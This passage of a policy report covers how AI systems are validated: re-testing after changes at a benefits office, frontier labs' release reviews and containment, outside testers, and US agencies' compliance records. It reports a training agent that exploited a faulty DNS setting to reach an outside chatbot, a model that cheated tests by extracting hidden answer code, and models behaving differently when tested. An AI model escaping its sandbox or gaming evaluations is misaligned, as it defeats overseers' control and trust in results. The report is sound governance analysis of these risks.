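CERRE suggests sorting changes by whether they affect the model, the surrounding system, its safeguards, or the people and organisations responsible for it. Some of the easiest changes to overlook don't change the model. In one of CERRE's examples, a personnel department uses the vendor's settings page to lower the cut-off for shortlisting job applicants. No code or training data has changed, but the system may now carry different risks.

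This table gives a starting point for the benefits office.

| Change | Technical re-test | Security re-test |
|---|---|---|
| The approval expires without a known change | Accuracy and group differences on recent claims | Access rights and current attack methods |
| The owner retrains the model on newer data | Accuracy, group differences and confidence scores on fresh claims | Origin of the new data, poisoning and leaks |
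| The vendor replaces the model | Everything that depends on the model's output | All AI-specific attacks |
| The owner changes a prompt or cut-off | Error rates and the number of claims sent for closer review | Planted instructions, if the prompt changed |
| The owner changes a filter | Whether it blocks or alters honest claims | Attacks designed to get past it |
| New claimants, languages or offices | A large enough sample from the new group | New types of documents and upload routes |
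| The system gets a new tool or permission | Complete tasks in a sandbox | What an attacker could now read, change or spend |
| Caseworkers spend less time on each claim | A new trial with caseworkers | Whether a person would still notice an attack |
| A connected system changes | Both systems together | Data and permissions that pass between them |
| An incident | The failed case and similar ones | The attack, close variations and the repair |

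Connected systems are a particular problem because improving one can make another worse. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set its alarms afterwards. The supplier makes a planned update to the first system that improves its accuracy for elderly patients. The second system then receives scores unlike those in its own tests, so its alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it. Assessed separately, the two systems might not count as substantially modified. The approval record should therefore list the other systems that use the first system's output, and their owners should hear about changes before release.

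The owner can propose which row of the table applies, but a validator should confirm it. Otherwise, the owner could avoid a month of testing by calling a new model a settings change.

### Updates that outrun validation

If a vendor updates its model every two weeks and a full validation takes six weeks, the vendor will have released three new versions by the time the validators finish. The simplest solution is for the system's owner to keep a fixed version and update it less often, for example once a quarter. If the vendor won't allow this, the owner and validators can agree in advance which updates need only a quick test and which test results would require full validation.

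A good quick test is for the validators to run the old and new versions on a stored set of 2,000 eligible claims and look at those where the results differ. Suppose the new version wrongly recommends refusing 30 people whom the old one accepted, but corrects 10 of the old version's wrongful refusals. The rate of wrongful refusals has risen by one percentage point. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in 450 such comparisons, so the decline is almost certainly real.

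Validators should compare each update with the last version that passed a full validation. If they compare it only with the previous version, small declines can add up unnoticed. Suppose an update may raise the wrongful refusal rate by up to 0.5 percentage points without triggering a full validation. A system whose rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.3 points with each update would pass every comparison with the previous version but exceed the 3% limit after four updates. The stored claims also become less useful as they age and developers learn which ones the system fails, so validators should replace some of them every quarter.

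Urgent security repairs sometimes can't wait for even a quick test. FedRAMP lets providers make emergency changes first and assess them afterwards. The benefits office could do the same, with caseworkers handling every claim until the validators have checked the repaired system.

A quick test can also miss changes in things it doesn't measure. Ferrario gives the example of a hospital triage system whose provider retrained it overnight for about a month during an outbreak of respiratory disease. The provider also changed how the system explained its decisions, and the hospital's own engineers made further changes outside the provider's direct oversight. Accuracy stayed stable, and the provider insisted the system was still the same. But clinicians found they could no longer use its explanations in discussions with patients' families, and many wanted a full reassessment. In the benefits office,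 the quick test should therefore also check a sample of the reasons the system gives caseworkers. If the validators still can't keep up with the updates, the office should let the system make fewer kinds of recommendation until they can.

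## Validation before release at frontier AI companies

The benefits office can design a fair test because it knows what its system is for and who will depend on it. A general-purpose model has no single intended use. The same model may draft a will, repair a bank's software and answer a teenager's question about medicine, so nobody can take a random sample of all its future uses or agree on the right answer to each. The companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier developers, do test accuracy, but the hardest part of their release reviews is estimating how much harm a model could do if people misused it or if it acted on its own.

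### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A developer checking whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon hopes for a low score, whereas the benefits system's owner hopes for a high one. Clumsy prompts and missing tools lower the score, so careless testing makes the model look safer than it is. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets EU and Californian rules, therefore treats one round of such tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had.

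The framework covers risks of severe harm, including incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI sorts models into three tiers. A first-tier model offers little more than a search engine does, or gives experts a small amount of help. A second-tier model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known threat. A third-tier model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or run the whole process through laboratory equipment without human help. OpenAI sets some test scores in advance as signs that a model may have reached a new tier, but calls the final decision a "holistic judgment". Using judgment is understandable because no single score can settle the matter, but it leaves more room to reinterpret an awkward result than the benefits office's 3% limit does.

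Rare failures matter when a model has many users. If people sent it 10,000 requests a day for help with a weapon, and it wrongly helped with one in 1,000, ten people a day would get help. By the rule of three, testers would need to try about 30,000 varied requests without a failure to show with about 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000.

### Risk before release

Validation just before public release comes too late for some of these risks. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were still being tested, and the company never planned to release the one mainly responsible. Use by staff also carries risks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some employees a model trained for long tasks, then paused access after they saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed.

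The most capable models can endanger the company that trains them. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the company's Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to reach that level. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, requires safeguards during development for a model at this level, whether or not OpenAI intends to release it.

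Outside testing has not always come early enough to help with internal risks. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked companies whether outside tests came before or after broad internal use. One said they came after. Another had finished its outside tests for cyber-offence, scheming and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) before such use, but described its overall answer as "partial".

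### Who assesses and who decides

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have written policies for severe risks. In the versions they published in 2025, people inside each company made the final decision about release.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. Senior management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Because the group's members are leaders from across the company, it is less separate from development than a bank's validation unit.

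Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, since revised, required staff to write one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether to proceed. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors.

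Google DeepMind has described the clearest internal separation between builders and testers. According to its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, people outside the model's development team run "assurance evaluations" to inform the release decision. They withhold the test prompts from the developers and share only general findings, which makes it harder to tune the model to the test. Internal councils review the plans for handling severe risks. Google's September 2025 framework also calls for a safety review before the company releases a model that has reached a critical capability level, and before some large internal deployments.

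Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 starts with a quick check for signs of dangerous capabilities and continues with a deeper assessment if the check finds any. The executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, receive the results and decide on deployment.

Companies give outside testers different levels of access. Google let several groups query Gemini 2.5 for weeks and design their own tests, but not examine the model's internals. Microsoft's framework allows for outside experts who meet its security standards. In 2025, Anthropic gave an early version of Claude Opus 4 to Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. Apollo had no power to stop a release, but it advised against deploying that version even inside the company. Anthropic released a later version that it said had largely fixed the problem Apollo found.

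METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, finds in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that frontier AI companies' safety policies share several features, including conditions for halting development and plans for internal and external oversight. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that new laws increasingly use these policies to hold companies to account. However, a company can make compliance easier by promising less.

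### OpenAI's pause and its three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's own process in detail. It divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release, and requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), covers the document in detail.

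| Stage | Where the model works | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without live internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Outside isolation, with access to the internet, internal chat, source code and company systems | Training the model to behave as intended, automatic filters and monitoring |
| Public release | With many more users, tasks and environments | The same training and filters, plus investigations of misuse |

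OpenAI tightened the research stage after two pauses. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback) for two weeks on its newest model meant for release. It was also holding back its largest planned training run. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, calling this a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models.

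The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An agent working on a search task in training found a faulty setting in DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. The company then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added blocks in two independent layers.

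OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, Campbell reported in October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). The company uses three barriers: a sandbox that limits what each model may do, a virtual machine that separates the job from the host computer, and a network boundary around the whole cluster. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break through these barriers. This is a sensible way to find ways out that a similar model might use, but the next model may be better at escaping than any of the testers.

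OpenAI also built a central "Control Room" that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The stop is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers don't each have to write a stop function. Output also stops if the Control Room itself fails. However, the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order, and in September most of the delay presumably came from people working out what had happened and what to do. Jobs now also stop automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which may therefore matter more.

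During the September pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power have long used them. For the benefits office's payments agent, one claim might be that no attack can redirect more than 50 payments a day, with a test of the daily limit as evidence. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that developers find hard to predict. The documents in use now may therefore fall well short of what an aviation regulator would accept.

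Before staff can use a model outside isolation, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and how easily monitors can spot misbehaviour. For example, a model that writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves this out. Some tests replay records of real work with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to see what the new model would have done. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI monitors all staff use of frontier models and looks especially for models sending confidential data where they shouldn't.

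Before public release, OpenAI runs a wider set of tests and automated attacks, reviews the alerts from staff use, and publishes the results in a "system card". Outside groups also test the most capable models. OpenAI describes these tests as part of the final stage, by which time employees may already have used the model on live company systems. OpenAI says it will stop training or withhold a model if the evidence falls short of its standard, but the company also judges whether that standard has been met.

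### How SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes an outside test of whether the model could help someone misuse biology. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, received access on 26 October and delivered its first findings four days later. On 6 November it received updated versions close to the planned release, which it had for only a week before delivering its final report on 13 November. SecureBio had 18 days in total, and OpenAI had four days between the final report and the launch.

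SecureBio had much more access than an ordinary customer. It tested versions with full safeguards, a version without the biological filters that surround the model, and an unreleased "railfree" version that also lacked the model's own safeguards. Testers can use the railfree version to measure what the model knows without interference from refusals. The other versions let them see which safeguard is blocking a response.

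GPT-6.2 Astra was highly capable in biology but not clearly more so than earlier models. In one test, SecureBio asked the model for help with evading screening, presumably the checks that suppliers make on orders for dangerous genetic material. The most important finding was that an early version rarely refused when the surrounding filters were turned off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test.

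The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so an ordinary user would probably not have noticed the fault. But it removed a second layer of protection. If the filters miss 1% of dangerous requests and the model refuses 90% of those, one dangerous request in 1,000 gets an answer, compared with one in 100 if the model never refuses. Testers might well have missed this difference if they had tested only the finished product.

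The example shows that a short outside test can find a defect in time for the developer to fix it. But the updated version got its perfect result on the same test that had exposed the defect, so the fix still needed testing on new requests. SecureBio also tested only biological risks, so its report doesn't show how the model handles a hacking tool or a company's payment system.

### Limits on what testers can see and publish

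More access doesn't guarantee a clear result. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the final model, a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. METR (2026) reports that the model tried to cheat more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden code containing the expected answer. METR's estimate of how long a task the model could complete depended heavily on how METR detected and scored this cheating. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than in normal use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on such "metagaming" in evaluations and training.

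METR did the work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its public summary. Some review is reasonable, since testers may see trade secrets or a working attack. But a communications team has a different job from a security team, and readers can't tell what METR would have written without the review. METR deserves credit for disclosing the arrangement at the top of its summary.

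In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. They will assess different aspects of safety, including how OpenAI prevents and detects unwanted behaviour in its models. The assessment protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes, and when assessors may publish.

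Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says the assessors have narrow assignments, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but isn't on an approved list, so an employee worried about a coming release might reasonably stay silent.

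OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the assessors have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Both sides could be right, since an assessor could have excellent access to a monitoring system without learning that its alerts go unanswered on weekends.

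### What governments require

The White House Accord is a set of promises that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic made in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. It originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on some in early December.

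By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal team that monitors model safety, an outside auditor, and a published timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore hire an auditor in December, release a new model in January, and receive the first audit report in June without missing a deadline.

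Under Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, the US government also asks developers for up to 30 days' access to a model before its first release to selected partners. An earlier draft had set the period at 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The request applies only to models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set that threshold and decide which models meet it, with no outside check for mistakes. Separately, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test early versions of their models, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with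 White House*.

The details of the federal review remained secret at first. In an open letter in September, ARI (2026), an AI policy group, and its allies urged President Trump to publish the framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics worry the government may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start. Secrecy makes sense for the exact test questions, but it is harder to justify for the procedure, such as who may see a model and what happens if it does badly.

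The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones, to test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. One way to show compliance is to follow a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed. Under the code, signatories should use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they can't find anyone suitable. In its public framework, OpenAI says only that it "may" obtain input from external experts, but this document is a summary and the full version may be firmer.

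Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The postponement of the Act's high-risk rules did not affect any of this. Companies don't need the Commission's approval before they release a model.

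California's frontier AI law also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and regularly give the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

| Rule or promise | What it asks for | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Internal safety team, outside auditor, controls and board review | No |
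| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days' early access to models above a classified threshold | No |
| Commerce Department agreements | Early versions for government testing | Companies choose whether to enter them |
| EU code of practice | Detailed risk assessment, with independent evaluators in many cases | No, but the duties behind it are |
| EU AI Act | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Yes |
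| California's frontier AI law | Published framework, reports on new models and on internal risks | Yes |

### Speed, secrecy and scarce experts

Companies have some good reasons to keep outside testing short. A delay postpones useful work, including security repairs that a stronger model could help with, and gives competitors time to catch up. But much of the testing can run alongside the company's own. SecureBio's 18 days would fit inside the 30 days that the US government may request, so companies could let outside groups like SecureBio test at the same time as the government.

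Secrecy is a stronger argument for restricting outside assessors. Anyone who steals a frontier model's files can remove its safeguards, and a detailed report on biological misuse could help an attacker. These are good reasons to keep testers in a secure room and withhold parts of their report, but not to restrict their interviews with staff or let a communications department approve the findings.

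Few people know enough about both frontier models and a field such as virology or hacking to run these tests, and AI companies employ many of them, so it is hard to find testers with no ties to the industry. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using research centres that the US government already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity, and they don't depend on developers for funding. Government officials would still make the final decision, much as they do when authorising cloud services. The proposal would add a step, but it addresses both secrecy and conflicts of interest.

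Critics mainly object that companies choose their own testers and decide what those testers may see. The Gujarat experiment described earlier gives some reason to worry, though it tested paid factory auditors, and a research group with a reputation to protect may behave better. SecureBio and METR both published results that were awkward for OpenAI. But a company can stop inviting a group that causes trouble, or give it a narrower assignment next time, and outsiders might never learn why.

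Governments are not yet well placed to replace these testers. In *Government lacks ability to verify AI labs' claims, experts say*, Geller (2026) reports that national security practitioners worried that the US government's dependence on the industry's expertise could let companies shape the rules in their own favour. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 of these practitioners. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that most were better prepared institutionally than in technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for controlling deployment. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI itself asks for stronger public institutions to run pre-deployment tests.

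Until governments have that capacity, companies could make their current arrangements much more convincing at modest cost. They could guarantee testers a minimum period with the version they intend to release, and restart that period if they change the version substantially. A neutral body could choose the testers and pay them from a common fund. Testers could publish their conclusions without approval, after a security check limited to dangerous details. For models as capable as Astra, the first outside test should take place before employees connect the model to the company's own systems.

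## What happened when US agencies had to apply such a gate

Frontier AI companies mostly set their own conditions for releasing a model, but US civilian agencies had to follow the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) rules for using AI. Under OMB memorandum M-25-21, they had until 3 April 2026 to apply minimum practices, including testing and an independent review, to every high-impact use. After that, they had to stop any use that neither complied nor had a waiver.

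The US agencies' experience is probably the best available evidence on how a mandatory gate works, because agencies had to publish some of the results. But it is better evidence about old systems than new ones. According to Biometric Update, agencies could keep running high-impact systems during the 365 days before the deadline, so for many systems they were deciding whether to switch off software that staff already used.

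### What agencies claimed in 2024

The Biden administration's earlier memorandum had set a similar deadline for December 2024. Clare Martorana, then the federal chief information officer, reported in *AI in Action* (2025) that by 16 December agencies had completed independent evaluations for more than 70% of the uses that could affect people's rights or safety.

The 70% most likely refers to the 227 such uses that MeriTalk reported from that month's inventory, which would mean at least 159 evaluations. Agencies later added more entries, and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 351 such uses for 2024. If agencies had evaluated none of the 124 additions, the share would fall to about 45%, but they may well have evaluated some. OMB had also given some agencies more time.

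### The 2025 inventory

In the next inventory, agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI and classified 445 of them, or 12%, as high-impact. According to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 215 of the 445 were at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a public register rebuilt from OMB's data file, counts the answers for each safeguard. These are some of the results for the 445 high-impact uses:

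| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 | 318 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

The 37 of 445 systems (8%) with a recorded independent review may not be all that were reviewed, because a blank entry doesn't mean that nobody did the review. Many agencies also didn't have to fill in these fields. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required answers to the safeguard questions only for fully deployed high-impact uses, and the 445 also include pilots, systems still in development and retired ones.

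VA alone could account for about two thirds of the 318 missing answers on independent review. Shortly before the deadline, it seems to have had 94 deployed high-impact uses, so it did not have to answer for about 120 of its 215. Its other entries were probably blank too, because VA added the safeguard sections to its public inventory only around the deadline. Among the 127 uses with an answer, agencies had completed the review for 37, or 29%.

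The data are also old. OMB last updated its file on 14 April 2026, but most entries seem to describe the situation before the deadline. If the file included completed reviews for VA's deployed systems, the total would be far higher than 37.

A "yes" is also weak evidence, because OMB asks agencies whether they have conducted an independent review, but not who did it or what they found. One of the answers in the file is "CAIO Review", which presumably means that the agency's own chief AI officer, whose job includes promoting AI, did the review.

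### How agencies responded to the deadline

In April, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. The answers varied widely (FedScoop, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

VA filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including software that helps doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved four others from "deployed" to "pre-deployment" or "retired", which exempted them from the requirements. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that didn't meet the requirements, but it didn't name those uses.

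NASA said that its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but it reported in its inventory that the independent review was unfinished and that it was still developing its monitoring. If the system was in full use, NASA should have obtained a waiver or switched it off. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also had a deployed high-impact use that didn't yet meet every requirement. EPA posted a new inventory on 7 April and revised it on 4 May, according to its *AI Use Case Inventory*.

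Hardly any agency reported a waiver. The Department of Energy waived the independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work, but it also classified the tool as not high-impact, so the waiver was apparently unnecessary. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) had earlier found that 17 of 20 agency compliance plans described a process for granting waivers, but none listed any that the agency had granted.

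Despite the lack of waivers, NASA and the EPA evidently hadn't met every requirement. The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had neither posted an update nor replied to the reporters. Homeland Security had been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but agencies had known about the deadline for a year.

Homeland Security eventually posted its update in July. In August, FedScoop reported that Justice still hadn't posted its own. The FBI, which is part of Justice, had disclosed nine deployed high-impact uses in January and had completed none of the requirements for them. MeriTalk reports that other parts of the department hadn't finished either, but said that all the work was under way. The public can't tell whether any of that work has since been completed.

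### Systems that left the high-impact category

An agency can also meet the deadline by deciding that a system isn't high-impact after all. The Energy Department did this in April for two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the EPA did it for a records management system. These decisions could well be right, since an assistant that helps staff draft documents may never influence a decision about anyone's rights.

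Other changes are harder to accept. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 (85%) kept an equivalent label in 2025 and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Eight other uses gained the label.

Agencies justified more than half of the 32 downgrades by saying that the AI's output wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision. The rule change explains some of these, because the 2024 category included AI that "significantly influenced" an outcome. But the downgraded systems include software that helps sort threats at FBI field offices. If the software ranks a real threat low, an agent may read about it too late, even though a person makes every decision.

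Agencies also decided that 110 uses OMB presumes to be high-impact are not, and put them in a separate category. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that Homeland Security had 46 of these in January, compared with 51 that it accepted as high-impact. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, suggests asking instead whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. This test would be easier to apply, but it would also cover many minor tools.

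The current wording isn't the only cause. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* reports that Homeland Security downgraded several immigration tools in 2024, under the older, broader definition.

Two inspectors general, who audit agencies from outside the normal chain of command, have since found uses that they think agencies misclassified. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) describes the more detailed case. VA treats its Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to medical appointments and drafts notes, as high-impact. It didn't apply that label to two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, so it didn't require the same safeguards for them. But staff were using the chat tools for similar work. Of 135 prompts staff had shared in one internal app, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes.

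VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. The inspector general rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that can end up in a patient's record. The review cites a study of AI-written clinical notes that found a 1.5% rate of invented content. The study classified 44% of those errors as ones that could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

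The inspector general searched VA's patient safety reports, which number about 180,000 a year, and found no mention of AI. This isn't very reassuring, because VA had no way to identify notes that AI had helped write. One VA leader defended the light oversight by saying the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". That fairly describes OMB's approach to risk acceptance, but it doesn't explain why the scribe needed testing and the chat tools didn't. VA agreed to develop guidance on safeguards for the chat tools, with a target date of April 2027, a year after OMB's deadline.

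The second agency, the Small Business Administration (SBA), had reported no high-impact uses. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), SBA's inspector general found in September that the agency had no process for identifying them. SBA had also left a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans out of its inventory. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, but SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent. SBA has since agreed to improve how it identifies high-impact uses.

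The same month, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the IRS had not yet assessed the risks of some of its AI uses.

### The Defense Department

The Defense Department doesn't have to publish an inventory, so outsiders depend on auditors. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, examines how the department applies "Responsible AI", its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. A central AI office writes the guidance, and the military services and defence agencies carry it out. Officials had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026.

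GAO asked ten parts of the Defense Department about one AI use each, and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) summarises the answers. Nine had established oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to. But four had not identified the system's operational risks, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor its output. Four said none of the requirements for their system matched the department's Responsible AI principles. Ten cases can't show how common these problems are, and some answers may be out of date because the survey took place in mid-2025.

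The evidence about the central office is more worrying. Its working council, where parts of the department discuss AI problems, didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four of those parts said working together could have helped with problems they faced during that time. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled only three of its ten Responsible AI positions by February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were unfinished.

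The office's reporting line has also changed. Until August 2025, it reported to the deputy secretary, the department's second-highest official. It now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose main job is to develop new technology. In January 2026, the department adopted a strategy that puts speed first. The people responsible for careful testing now work for an official under pressure to deliver quickly, an arrangement that managerial independence is supposed to prevent.

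The Pentagon also has an independent office that oversees the operational testing of major weapons. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff to 46, about half its previous size, and to end its contractor support. It is unclear how much AI testing the smaller office can still oversee. The cuts leave fewer people to notice if the tests get worse, though they don't prove that the tests have.

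### Signs of a gate that exists only on paper

GAO officials told Military Times that a central principle of AI oversight is "Show me, don't just tell me." An outsider can check several things even when records are incomplete.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) put two AI systems into use before finishing their reviews. It began using AI to score job applicants' résumés in January 2026, while testing and independent review were still in progress. It had also been using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from their faces or fingerprints, since May 2025, but by January it still hadn't finished the impact assessment or set up an appeal process. Both systems were within the Office of Management and Budget's transition year, so ICE didn't necessarily breach the requirements.

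Another sign is that an agency deletes its records when it changes a system's status. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes two examples from July. Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason, and erased the safeguard entries it had already filled in. ICE moved a licence-plate tool that had been operational since September 2025 back to a pilot, and deleted entries that had all read "in progress". If ICE really has reduced its use of the tool, it could show this by publishing the pilot's size and end date.

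Long delays before a use appears in the inventory are also a bad sign. In July, ICE changed a translation tool for immigration interviews from "pre-deployment" to "deployed", but gave its start date as June 2025. Anyone relying on the earlier inventory would have thought there was still time to object.

The number of reviewers also matters. In 2024, pending reviews at the FBI's AI Ethics Council had been waiting an average of 170 days, according to Biometric Update. A long queue can mean that reviewers are thorough and that systems wait for their approval, but it also gives staff a strong reason to avoid review, for example by calling a system a pilot.

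These signs show where to ask for the test report, the reviewer's name and the date of the decision, though none of them proves that a system is unsafe. An agency with a working gate should be able to produce all three within a day or two.

### Where the gate seems to have worked

VA withdrew four high-impact uses, about 4% of those it had deployed, when the requirements took effect. This is the best evidence that the deadline made a difference. Labor's statement also suggests that it did, but nobody can check the statement without knowing which systems the department stopped.

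Homeland Security's July update also has some encouraging changes. ICE retired its résumé screener after about six months. It also retired "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate, from one to five, how likely people were to disappear while their immigration cases were pending. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool called Answer Engine as high-impact and reported on its safeguards, though it said an appeal process didn't apply.

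ICE didn't explain either retirement, so it's unclear whether the gate caused them. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guesses that Hurricane Score didn't help ICE in the way it had hoped. MeriTalk reports that VA listed 72 of its 367 uses as retired, and VA didn't list the reasons in its inventory either. Some may have failed a review, while others may have lost their funding or been replaced by a better product.

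OMB could fix much of this by adding two questions to its form, asking why the agency retired or downgraded a system and whether a reviewer's finding contributed to the decision. Agencies already know the answers, so responding would take little work. The questions would also give credit to agencies whose reviewers stop a bad system, since those cases currently look the same in the inventory as cancelled contracts.
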